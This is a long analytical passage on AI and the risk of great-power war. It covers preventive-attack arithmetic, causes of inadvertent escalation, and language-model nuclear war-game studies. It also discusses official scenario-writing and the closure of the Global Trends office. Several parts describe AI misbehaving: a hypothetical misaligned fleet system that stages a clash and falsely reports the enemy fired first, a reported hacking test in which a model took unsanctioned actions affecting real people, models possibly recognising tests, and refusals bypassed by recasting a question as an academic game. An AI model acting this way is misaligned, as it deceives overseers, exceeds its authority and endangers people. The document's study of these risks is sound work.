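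Computing power is also an imperfect measure of a lead. China can buy or smuggle foreign chips as well as make its own. The Government Office for Science considers China the leader in open-weight systems, despite its shortage of chips. Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote another chapter of the 2025 collection, suggests that Chinese leaders might let the Americans reach artificial general intelligence first and then copy it, expecting to make better use of it. An attack on American laboratories would destroy the research that such a "fast follower" was hoping to steal.

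### What the rival can see and do

Both countries can see data centres from space. Epoch AI used satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate Horinger's capacity over time. It is much harder to observe what the chips are running. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without new reporting rules, the US government can't know how China uses its computing power. Spies inside a laboratory could learn more, but a government may not believe a report that sounds like science fiction.

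RAND researchers argue in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. They also see no obvious moment to attack, because an AI system may become dangerous through many small improvements, whereas a country that builds a nuclear weapon eventually has to test it or hide it somewhere.

Uncertainty can make waiting more attractive. Suppose Sudland gives a probability *r* to Norland's chance of winning rising to 85 percent next year, and otherwise expects the odds to stay even. If they stay even, war next year is worth 0.5 × 500 − 15 = 235 to Norland. Sudland can then keep up to 265 later and get up to 365 in total. Waiting is therefore worth at most

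190*r* + 365(1 − *r*),

which is more than 285 as long as *r* is below about 0.46. Sudland waits if it thinks a breakthrough is possible but less likely than not. One convincing but false report could push *r* above that point, which is a danger if governments rely on a few secret sources.

In the 2025 collection, Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because companies and governments neglect safety and security to keep up. Openness seems the more useful part of Kreps's proposal, because a fast race in which each side hides its results would leave governments less time to discover that they were wrong.

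An attack also has to work. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists possible Chinese attacks on American AI, from cyberattacks and secret sabotage to assassinations, missile strikes and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics. The mildest attacks are the easiest to hide but may do the least damage. The American think tank CNAS (2025) notes that cyberattacks played a relatively modest role when Russia invaded Ukraine, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. AI could make cyberattacks more effective, but an AI company that expects an attack can also use AI to defend itself.

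Sabotage could be valuable to Sudland even if it delayed Norland's gain by only a year. Sudland could then get up to 200 in the first two years and 400 − (0.85 × 400 − 15) = 75 over the last four, for a total of up to 275, almost as much as war is worth to it. Governments are therefore more likely to try sabotage than an open attack, and sabotage used as a deterrent relies on the same calculation. The calculation leaves out the chance that Norland discovers who sabotaged it and starts the war itself.

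### Who would strike, and how to avoid it

Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. In that case, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. He gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25 percent that China attacks and the United States backs down, which is not the probability of war. Delaney doesn't calculate the chance of the more dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, but his estimates put it at about 17 percent.

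*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) argues that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly. In most of the official accounts that discuss an attack, however, the weaker side strikes first.

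The example shows why the leader might be more tempted to attack than its rival. Suppose Norland already has an 85 percent chance of winning but expects Sudland to catch up next year. War now is worth 0.85 × 600 − 15 = 495 to Norland. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year and 265 later, for a total of 365. Norland therefore gains at least 130 by attacking, compared with at least 95 for Sudland in the original example. The leader is also more likely to win. A planner who worries only that a desperate China will attack may therefore overlook the risk that an American government will attack because it fears losing its lead.

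Bargaining could remove the motive for either attack. Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength. If Norland shared enough technology to keep its chance of winning at 60 percent, both sides could do at least as well as they would by fighting. But sharing could also help a rival that intended to attack anyway, and Norland couldn't take the technology back.

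Chip exports raise the same problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. The think tank sees this as a reason not to sell them, because the sales would shrink the American lead. The theory of preventive war gives some reason to welcome a smaller lead, but this is a weak case for exports if China's leaders aren't considering war.

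Patell and Guest would rather have the United States show that it won't use a decisive advantage to threaten other countries' survival. They think this would be hard if everyone were certain that the United States would gain such an advantage, but easier if Chinese leaders are unsure whether the advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it and whether it would abuse it. A modest promise might then be enough. But the promise has to bind future presidents too, and the usual penalties for breaking a promise, such as a bad reputation, would matter little to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

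One suggestion is to build the promise into the AI. Delaney describes a system instructed not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a limit on itself. China would also need some way to check that the United States wasn't running a different system elsewhere.

Making a surprise attack less useful requires less trust. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, much as the superpowers protected their nuclear forces during the Cold War. This could discourage China from striking data centres. But it wouldn't reassure China about what the surviving data centres were for, so China would also need to protect its own forces.

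## Whether leaders, fast machines or misaligned AI start the escalation

Officials worry that a government might attack because it fears a rival's lead in AI, but they also worry about a war that no government intends. Such a war could start because leaders misread the other side, automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, or a misaligned AI system pursues a goal of its own. All of these count as inadvertent escalation, but they need different remedies.

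Suppose an uncrewed Norland boat sinks an uncrewed Sudland boat in the strait one night, and the two countries are soon at war.

If the leaders are to blame, the sinking is a minor accident in which the Norland boat's steering fails and it rams the other boat. Sudland's cabinet meets the next morning with advisers and a phone line to Norland's capital. Its members have expected a blockade for months, so they take the sinking for the start of one and mine the strait. Norland takes the mines for preparation for an invasion. Both governments have time to think, and a frank phone call might prevent the war.

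Suppose fast machines started the escalation. The Norland boat fired a warning shot, which its program allows, and the Sudland boat's program then required it to fire back and call for help. If each exchange takes five seconds and doubles the number of boats firing, 2^8 or 256 boats are firing after 40 seconds. An officer who needs a minute to understand the alarm and order a stop is too late, even though every boat did what its designers intended. If each boat had to wait for a person's approval after its first shot, the fight would have ended after two shots. But such a boat would be easy to sink in a real attack, so neither navy wants to be the only one with that rule.

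In the scenario where misaligned AI starts the escalation, one AI system commands Norland's whole fleet. The navy trained it to keep the strait open, but it learned to seek more boats and fewer restrictions, which the admirals gave it after every clash. It therefore arranges another clash and reports that Sudland attacked first. Slowing everything down wouldn't help much, because the system can wait. A phone call might not help either, because Norland's officers would believe the false report and repeat it.

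In each case, Sudland sees only that one of its boats has stopped transmitting. Norland may not know the cause either unless it keeps good records. The causes can also combine, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where misaligned systems deceive the generals. An investigator who looked only at the generals would blame human misjudgement.

### The causes in the official accounts

| Account | Leaders misread the other side | Automated systems react too fast | Misaligned AI |
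| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Intelligence Council | In "Orbits", AI advisers mistake warnings for aggression | Expects more automation and less time to decide | Lists runaway AI among unlikely global dangers |
| NSCAI | A person or machine may misread a signal | Systems may interact in untested ways | Malfunctions only |
| Ottawa workshop | Rivals may misjudge who is ahead | Haste may put unreliable systems in charge | A superintelligence may help one power while preparing to turn on it |
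| US threat assessment, 2026 | Miscalculation, and accidents near the Senkaku islands | No view | Concern about human control, with no link to war |
| Government Office for Science, Take-Off | Doubt about who is attacking | Automatic cyber operations shorten decisions | The leading system hides its misalignment and runs critical systems |

All five accounts include misreading, a problem between leaders that predates AI. Misaligned AI has a major role only in the Ottawa workshop's Rogue ASI and in Take-Off, the most extreme of the five British scenarios in the 2026 set. The Government Office for Science summarises Take-Off as a future in which "misaligned systems pose severe risks", but the misaligned system in it doesn't provoke a foreign country. The Office describes both the hidden misalignment and the tense race without explaining how one might affect the other.

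In its 2023 paper on future risks, the UK government found too little evidence to rule out that misaligned AI could threaten human existence, though many experts considered this highly unlikely. To pose that threat, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. In Take-Off, people hand over that control. Starting a war could require much less, since Norland's fleet system could do it with one convincing provocation if nobody checked its reports for a few days.

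### A war game with autonomous forces

Well before current AI systems existed, a RAND working group feared that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received wrong information, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

RAND then examined fast machines in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), which includes a war game. Human players fought a conventional conflict with forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give those systems. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Three AI risk organisations cited this game when they warned NSCAI about a "flash war".

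The players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve, much as a government might put its troops on alert. This makes some sense, because a fleet that will fire without human approval is more frightening than one that has to wait for it. But removing the need for approval also removes the time in which somebody could stop a mistake. The change is also a poor signal, because Sudland can't check which setting Norland's boats are on.

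Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. One likely reason is that an attack on a crewed ship kills people. They also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If a Sudland boat switched off its targeting radar and turned away, a Norland officer would probably recognise a retreat, but a program might only register that an armed boat had become harder to track.

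Like the story in "Orbits", a single game can show what might happen but not how often it would. The game's designers also have to decide in advance how future weapons will behave, so the result depends partly on their assumptions. The researchers called their work exploratory and recommended games with other scenarios.

### Language models as national leaders

Getting experienced people to play a war game many times is expensive. Since 2024, researchers have instead put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries.

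In an influential 2024 experiment, Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by putting copies of each in charge of eight countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the simulation covered 14 days and began with an invasion, a cyberattack or neither. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All of them escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and without a predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation and that nuclear attacks were rare. It also reports similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models.

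#### Payne's nuclear crises

In the best-known recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model saw the other's action until both had chosen.

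At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent of the games reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. The table shows how often each model took these steps.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
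| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models sometimes became less violent, but none ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

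GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the game had a deadline. In one such game it showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would use only conventional forces on the next turn. Instead, GPT-5.2 ordered a large nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". A model that looks safe in a test without a deadline might not be safe in a crisis with an ultimatum. But this comparison relies on only four games without a deadline and eight with one, and the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

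#### Objections to the experiment

The rules of Payne's game favour escalation. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a side with enough territory wins, so a model that makes concessions is usually playing badly. Real leaders can also gain by acting more forcefully than a rival, but they can sometimes give up a strait without losing anything they value more.

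The simulated accidents are another problem. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. A critical essay, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents could only make an action more severe. There were 46 accidents, and they produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 hadn't chosen all-out war in either of those games, and each ended before it could explain, while Gemini deliberately chose all-out war in the third.

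This is a good objection to calling GPT-5.2 willing to destroy the world, but it is less reassuring about the model's behaviour, since the model did choose an extensive nuclear campaign.

The essay also objects to headlines about nuclear use in 95 percent of games, because no model used nuclear weapons in more than 11 percent of its actions. Both figures can be right. If a model has an 11 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn and the turns are independent, it has about a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.89^20) of using them at least once in 20 turns. For a real crisis, the chance of at least one use matters more, but it depends heavily on how many turns the crisis lasts.

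A model that starts a simulated nuclear war also loses only a game, whereas a president who starts a real one may lose family, friends and country. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point instead to what the models were trained on. Much of what strategists have published concerns threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The training material contained much less about accepting defeat or ending a war.

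Panda and Reddie conclude that these games provide evidence about language models but not about human leaders. That seems right, but the main worry remains. If Sudland's defence ministry asks a model for advice during a crisis, the model's tendency to recommend threats matters, whatever the reason for it.

Human players escalate too, so a high escalation rate among models means little without a human comparison. Payne's game had no human players, but Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, though that game had no nuclear options and the models it tested are now old.

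Ideally, researchers would give human players an AI adviser in some games and not in others. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, shows that randomised crisis games with experienced people are feasible. In early 2023, CSIS ran games for players with at least ten years of national security experience and varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI.

#### A larger test with a calmer result

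In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They changed the country that the model advised and added sentences to some scenarios to produce 9,514 questions, and asked each model every question five times.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of their answers about escalation, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so different models can't fully explain the contrast with Payne's results. Jensen and colleagues asked separate multiple-choice questions, in which a model had no score to improve and no opponent who had just taken its territory. A long crisis is probably more dangerous than its individual decisions suggest,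 and Payne's rules probably also caused much of the escalation.

The instability of the answers is at least as worrying as the average. All five attempts produced the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack on some attempts but not on others. A minister who received such advice might have received the opposite by asking again. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

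The answers also varied by country. Averaged over the models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea recommended nuclear threats or use, compared with 10 percent for the United States. The difference may reflect the countries' nuclear policies, which often came up in the models' answers, rather than bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share by at most 8 percentage points.

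Even the language of the question can change a model's advice. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised a fictional country with nuclear weapons in a conflict with one that had none. Only the language varied, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several models had refused to answer when asked directly about launching a strike, but all nine took part once the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence about what it would recommend if the same decision were described differently.

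These experiments are mostly relevant to how leaders misread a crisis, with a model as the leader or the leader's adviser. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but a model could still influence the options those humans see. The experiments reveal little about fast machines, because each player waits for the other before the next turn. They also aren't good evidence of misaligned AI, because a model that uses nuclear weapons to win a game may be doing roughly what it was told to do. By contrast, Norland's fleet system in the strait starts a clash for a purpose nobody gave it.

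### What is known about misaligned AI

The best evidence on misalignment comes from AI companies and the people who check their work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, and that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also listed ways it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believed, or their abilities and tendencies changing suddenly as they grew larger.

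METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker in light of examples it had left out of the public version.

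The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR states that the company removed nothing and that the conclusions didn't change. That makes the criticism more credible, though it doesn't make up for the reviewers' limited access.

There is also direct evidence that a model can exceed its instructions. In 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Going too far in one task is different from pursuing a hidden goal for months, but it could still start a crisis. If Norland told a system to break into a Sudland port's computers and the system continued into the missile-warning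 network, Sudland would have little reason to believe that Norland hadn't intended it.

There is good reason to take misaligned AI seriously as a possible cause of war, but little evidence that systems in use in 2026 would start one on purpose. Whether it becomes a likely cause depends on how quickly AI abilities grow compared with methods for detecting misalignment. The METR reviewers' reason for optimism weakens as models improve, unless safeguards improve too.

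This evidence is also hard to apply to armed forces. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies, and Anthropic's report also focuses mostly on internal use. A company can usually read what its agents write and cut off their access. A navy may lose contact with its boats because of enemy jamming, and the enemy may also feed the boats false data to make them misbehave. Secrecy also makes outside review harder.

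Limited abilities are also less reassuring in a military system because it is given weapons. A misaligned model in an office would need considerable skill to acquire dangerous tools unnoticed, whereas Norland's fleet system already has 200 armed boats, and its operators expect it to use them.

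## Why official scenarios give no odds and rarely depict a great-power war

Official writers treat misjudgement, fast machines and misaligned AI as dangers, but they rarely depict any of them leading to a war between great powers, and they don't estimate how likely their scenarios are.

The British AI scenarios of 2023 and 2026, the five in *Global Trends 2040*, "Orbits" and the Ottawa scenarios all lack probabilities. The UK Ministry of Defence has described the five scenarios in its own foresight report as "hypothetical" and "illustrative". The closest thing to an exception is the British list of wildcards from 2023, which the Government Office for Science considered possible but not likely. American intelligence agencies use words such as "likely" in estimates and threat assessments rather than in scenarios.

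Official scenarios give dates more often than odds. In the Government Office for Science's Open Frontier scenario, for example, the leading AI companies lose value in 2028, which sets off a wider market correction. But the office offers this as part of a story, not as a forecast.

A few accounts do touch on war. Open Frontier includes a "conflict in East Asia" between unnamed countries, and Unpredictable Advanced AI includes conflicts between blocs. In "Orbits," a nuclear weapon explodes, but the crisis is between India and Pakistan. The Ottawa participants listed a third world war among their fears without describing how it would unfold. None of the accounts describes how a first incident between the United States and China leads to open war.

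### The stated reasons for leaving out odds

The Government Office for Science says that estimating likelihoods was outside the scope of its 2026 report. It also says scenarios are for "deep uncertainty", in which people don't even know the range of possible outcomes. In its view, this uncertainty "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities".

A probability can express uncertainty without resolving it. The US intelligence agencies judged in 2024 that grey-zone conflict was likely to increase through 2030, the year in which the British scenarios are set. It is therefore possible to state how likely something is even several years ahead.

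The Office also omits odds because it thinks planners should test a policy against every scenario and look for actions that work in several of them. Backup radars, for instance, are useful whether the main ones fail because of a fault or an attack, so a ministry can buy them without knowing the odds. This works less well when two scenarios call for opposite policies, as they might on whether to rely on American AI, because a minister who has to choose needs some idea of which scenario is more likely.

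The Office's description of its method contains a better argument against odds. The scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, and the future could combine elements of several or move from one to another, so probabilities for the five wouldn't have to add up to 100 percent. A detailed story is also very unlikely to come true as a whole. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. A minister would learn very little from that figure about the main danger in the story.

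But the Office could give odds for parts of the scenarios. Its three paths for AI capability barely overlap and together cover most of what it considers plausible by 2030. Even a rough split, such as 20, 60 and 20 percent, would help a department decide how much work to put into each path.

The US National Intelligence Council has also worried about seeming too exact. The Nation's *Delusions of the US Intelligence Apparatus* reports that the council dropped the year from the title of the 2017 edition of *Global Trends* for fear of "false precision". But the next edition had 2040 in its title, and ODNI's archived website lists the 2017 edition as *Global Trends 2035*.

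Despite these reasons, officials could still depict a great-power war, since a scenario can describe a war without giving its probability. They may leave it out because they think it is unlikely. According to ODNI's *ATA 2025 Unclassified Report* (2025), America's main adversaries challenge the United States while "trying to avoid direct war", though fighting with one of them could draw in another. That would be a good reason to leave war out of a forecast of the most likely future, but a poor one to leave it out of scenarios meant to challenge what officials already believe.

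### A government that may not act

The British scenarios follow another rule that matters more for war, which is that the UK government introduces no new policies to shape AI. The Government Office for Science applied this "policy off" rule to the 2023 set and kept it in 2026, although it admitted in the first report that it was implausible to imagine the government doing nothing before 2030.

The rule allows a fair test of a policy such as a retraining scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI, because an official can imagine the labour market with and without the scheme and compare the two. It works much less well for escalation, which consists largely of governments responding to each other, since doing nothing in a crisis is also a response.

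Suppose officials in Westland, an ally of Norland, are writing a scenario under the British rule. In it, the crisis in the strait gets worse, and Norland asks to station bombers at a Westland airfield. If Westland agrees, Sudland may attack the airfield before the bombers arrive. If Westland refuses, Norland can threaten fewer targets and may be more willing to negotiate. If Westland doesn't answer, Norland has to plan as if it had refused. The officials can't choose any of these responses without assuming a policy, so their scenario ends at the request, when the situation is tense but nobody has fired.

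Take-Off stops at about that point, although the Office doesn't give the rule as the reason. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because it applies only to British policy. The American and Chinese governments both act in the scenario, so the Office could have described the first days of a war between them, up to the moment when Washington asked London for help. The Office also seems to bend the rule in Augmented Growth, where the Five Eyes countries, including Britain, have agreed on safety standards for AI, so the British government must have done something.

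American scenario writers have more freedom. The National Intelligence Council doesn't propose policies in *Global Trends*, but its scenarios can include American decisions. This let the council depict both escalation to nuclear use and the de-escalation that followed in "Orbits".

British authors could achieve something similar while still keeping British policy out of the written scenario, as their rule requires. They could write the crisis up to the point where London has to decide, let the officials in a workshop make the decision, and have the organisers describe what the other countries do next. The outcome would depend heavily on the organisers' assumptions about Washington and Beijing, but the officials would have to defend a decision.

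### What a reader loses without odds

The main argument for giving odds is that a government can't prepare equally for every danger. Suppose a ministry has £1 billion to spend on one of two dangers, and the money would halve the damage from whichever it chose. A cyberattack that blacks out the country has a 30 percent chance of happening and would do £20 billion of damage. A great-power war would do £2,000 billion of damage.

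Spending on the blackout saves 0.3 × 20 / 2 = £3 billion on average. If *p* is the probability of war, spending on the war saves £2,000*p* / 2 = £1,000*p* billion. The war is therefore the better choice if *p* is above 0.3 percent. The ministry only needs to know whether *p* is above 0.3 percent, but it can't learn that from a scenario without odds. An estimate would be valuable but shaky, because it is hard for anyone to tell a 0.1 percent chance of war from a 1 percent chance.

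A scenario that stops at tension also leaves out the events planners most need to consider. In Take-Off, states are afraid and reckless, but the first serious attack could be a blockade, a cyberattack on radars or a clash between drones. A stockpile of chips would help in a blockade but not against drones. Without the later steps, nobody can work out when a phone call or a concession might still have prevented the war.

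The usual reply is that a single vivid path to war creates false confidence. Details make a story easier to imagine, so a minister who has read ten gripping pages about a blockade in 2029 may prepare for that blockade and neglect everything else. This is a good objection to publishing one story, but a weaker one to publishing three short stories that start in different ways and come with rough odds.

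Leaving out the odds can also mislead readers. Someone given five scenarios without probabilities may assume each has a one in five chance, which would give Take-Off a 20 percent chance that nobody had estimated. The experts who chose the original set weren't voting on likelihood, so there is no reason to think the scenarios are equally likely.

Odds and scenarios can also be used together. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* combined a survey of foreign policy experts with four possible worlds for 2035. A government could also estimate the chance of war within each of its scenarios. Suppose it put the chance of a great-power war by 2035 at 4 percent if AI takes off and 1 percent if it doesn't. A minister who thinks a take-off has a 30 percent chance would get an overall risk of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 percent, while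 one who thinks it has a 60 percent chance would get 2.8 percent. They could then see how much their disagreement about AI matters for defence without having to resolve it.

Organisations outside government already mix the two forms. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* warns that the future is impossible to predict, though the think tank also asked hundreds of experts what they expected. The Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks*, an annual list from another American think tank, draws on its authors' experience of forecasting at the National Intelligence Council and uses what they call "the language of intelligence". Officials could presumably produce something similar, but publishing it would be riskier for them. If a government announced a 30 percent chance of war with China, Beijing might suspect it of preparing for one, and investors might sell before reading the reasoning.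 The British and American documents don't give this reason for leaving out odds, so it is only a plausible guess.

### The edition of Global Trends that never appeared

Politics clearly kept one set of official scenarios from the public. The National Intelligence Council's Strategic Futures Group, whose main job was to write *Global Trends* every four years, had drafted an edition for 2025.

In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, fired the council's acting chair and deputy chair. According to Nextgov's *US spy chief announces plans to shrink ODNI* (2025), this followed an assessment that contradicted President Trump's claim that Venezuela's president was overseeing a violent gang in the United States. Just Security reports that Gabbard's deputy chief of staff accused the two officials of "politicizing intelligence". It also says the council's process gained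 a new review group, reportedly to check sensitive assessments before the other agencies formally discussed them. LeadingAge Ohio identifies the fired deputy as Maria Langan-Riekhof. According to Surf Wiki, she had led the Strategic Futures Group when it wrote the 2021 edition.

On 20 August, ODNI (2025) announced a reorganisation that would cut its size by more than 40 percent. The Strategic Futures Group was among the offices it closed. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gave three grounds:

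- The group had neglected the purpose for which the government created it.
- Members of the intelligence community's "deep state" had used it to push a partisan agenda.
- Gabbard's team had reviewed the 2025 draft and found that it broke professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda "that ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

A breach of analytic standards would be a serious fault, because planners might rely on the report for years. But the fact sheet doesn't identify a faulty passage or the standard it broke, and outsiders can't check the claim without the draft. Running counter to the president's priorities isn't an analytic error. Long-range foresight is useful partly because it can show a president where current priorities might fail.

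Cost doesn't seem to have been the main reason. The fact sheet lists annual savings of $7 million to $40 million for each of four other bodies that ODNI was shrinking or closing, but gives no figure for this group. The fact sheet does show a general preference for near-term work. Gabbard also told the intelligence agencies' research arm to work on immediate problems instead of long-term ideas that might never be relevant.

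Former officials objected to Gabbard's elimination of *Global Trends*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the report had ever pursued a political agenda and called her criticism of the staff "basically offensive and wrong", according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. He also warned that the country might be less prepared for threats such as climate change.

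Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, made a more detailed case in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He argued that the accusations "sound nonsensical" to anyone who knows the series. It is probably further removed from current policy debates than anything else the agencies produce except narrow technical reports, because its authors look fifteen to twenty years ahead and identify problems without proposing solutions. He also noted that earlier editions had raised the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration. Those editions make a partisan plot seem unlikely, but they can't establish what was in the 2025 draft.

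Some former officials suspected that the draft was rejected because of its warnings about climate change, which they told The New York Times had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. The annual threat assessment had also left out climate change a few months earlier, which fits with their suspicion, although Gabbard said she hadn't told the agencies to avoid the subject (Axios, *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list*, 2025). But this is still an inference. No public evidence shows that climate change was the reason for the rejection, and there is even less to suggest that AI or war with China was.

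#### No successor by December 2026

Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and Bill Pulte, the acting director, soon began further staff cuts (*New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Jay Clayton took over in August and reversed several of his predecessors' projects. He wants to return the office to its "traditional" functions, such as coordinating the agencies' work, according to Palmer's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026).

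The CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council in 2025 and resumed work on only some of them in 2026, according to *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026). A new *Global Trends* would be harder to produce without the CIA's help.

By early December 2026, neither the draft nor a successor had appeared in public, and the archived official website still listed the 2021 edition as current. The council usually publishes in the first months of a presidential term, after months of work under the previous administration, so the next edition would normally come in 2029. If it does, the gap between editions will be eight years, and the council's most recent public scenarios will predate ChatGPT until then.

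The closure explains why there is no newer American set, but not why the older scenarios avoid a great-power war. It could make future authors more cautious. After the firings in May 2025, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that employees could only conclude that their jobs depended on analysis "aligned with the President's political agenda", according to PBS News' *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials*. An analyst who believed this might hesitate to write a scenario in which an American president attacks China to preserve a lead in AI. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a scenario for this reason, but it would be hard to detect scenarios that analysts chose not to write.

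### Naming China and Taiwan

American official texts are generally more direct than British ones about where a war might start. In May 2026, for example, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* included a section on a task force to warn of a crisis between China and Taiwan.

| Text | China | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British scenarios, 2026 | Named in most of the stories | Not named in the stories, which refer to "conflict in East Asia" and "strategically sensitive areas" |
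| *Global Trends 2040* | Named as the main rival of the United States | Named, and under Chinese pressure to discuss unification |
| US threat assessment, 2026 | Named | Named, with a judgement about a possible invasion in 2027 |
| Senate bill, 2026 | Named | Named in the title of the proposed "China-Taiwan Strategic Warning Task Force" |

The British paper discusses Taiwan's chip factories in its evidence annex, so it doesn't avoid Taiwan altogether. It is also inconsistent about naming China. Slow Burn warns that slower progress could help "China" overtake the United States in AI, while Open Frontier makes almost the same point about "an adversary nation". A strict diplomatic rule would probably have produced more consistent wording, so uneven editing may explain some of the vagueness. The Office gives no reason for the vagueness.

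The vagueness makes the scenarios harder to use. A "conflict in East Asia" could be a war over Taiwan or a war in Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI chips need. China might start the first, while North Korea might start the second without China's approval. A British official planning for a chip shortage would want to know which war it was, which other supplies it would interrupt and which government to contact to try to stop it.

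## How official and nongovernmental expectations have held up

Readers can't score a scenario that gives no probability, but they can compare it with what happened. They can check whether events stayed within the range the scenarios covered, whether the authors' shared assumptions held, and whether the authors chose the right critical uncertainties.

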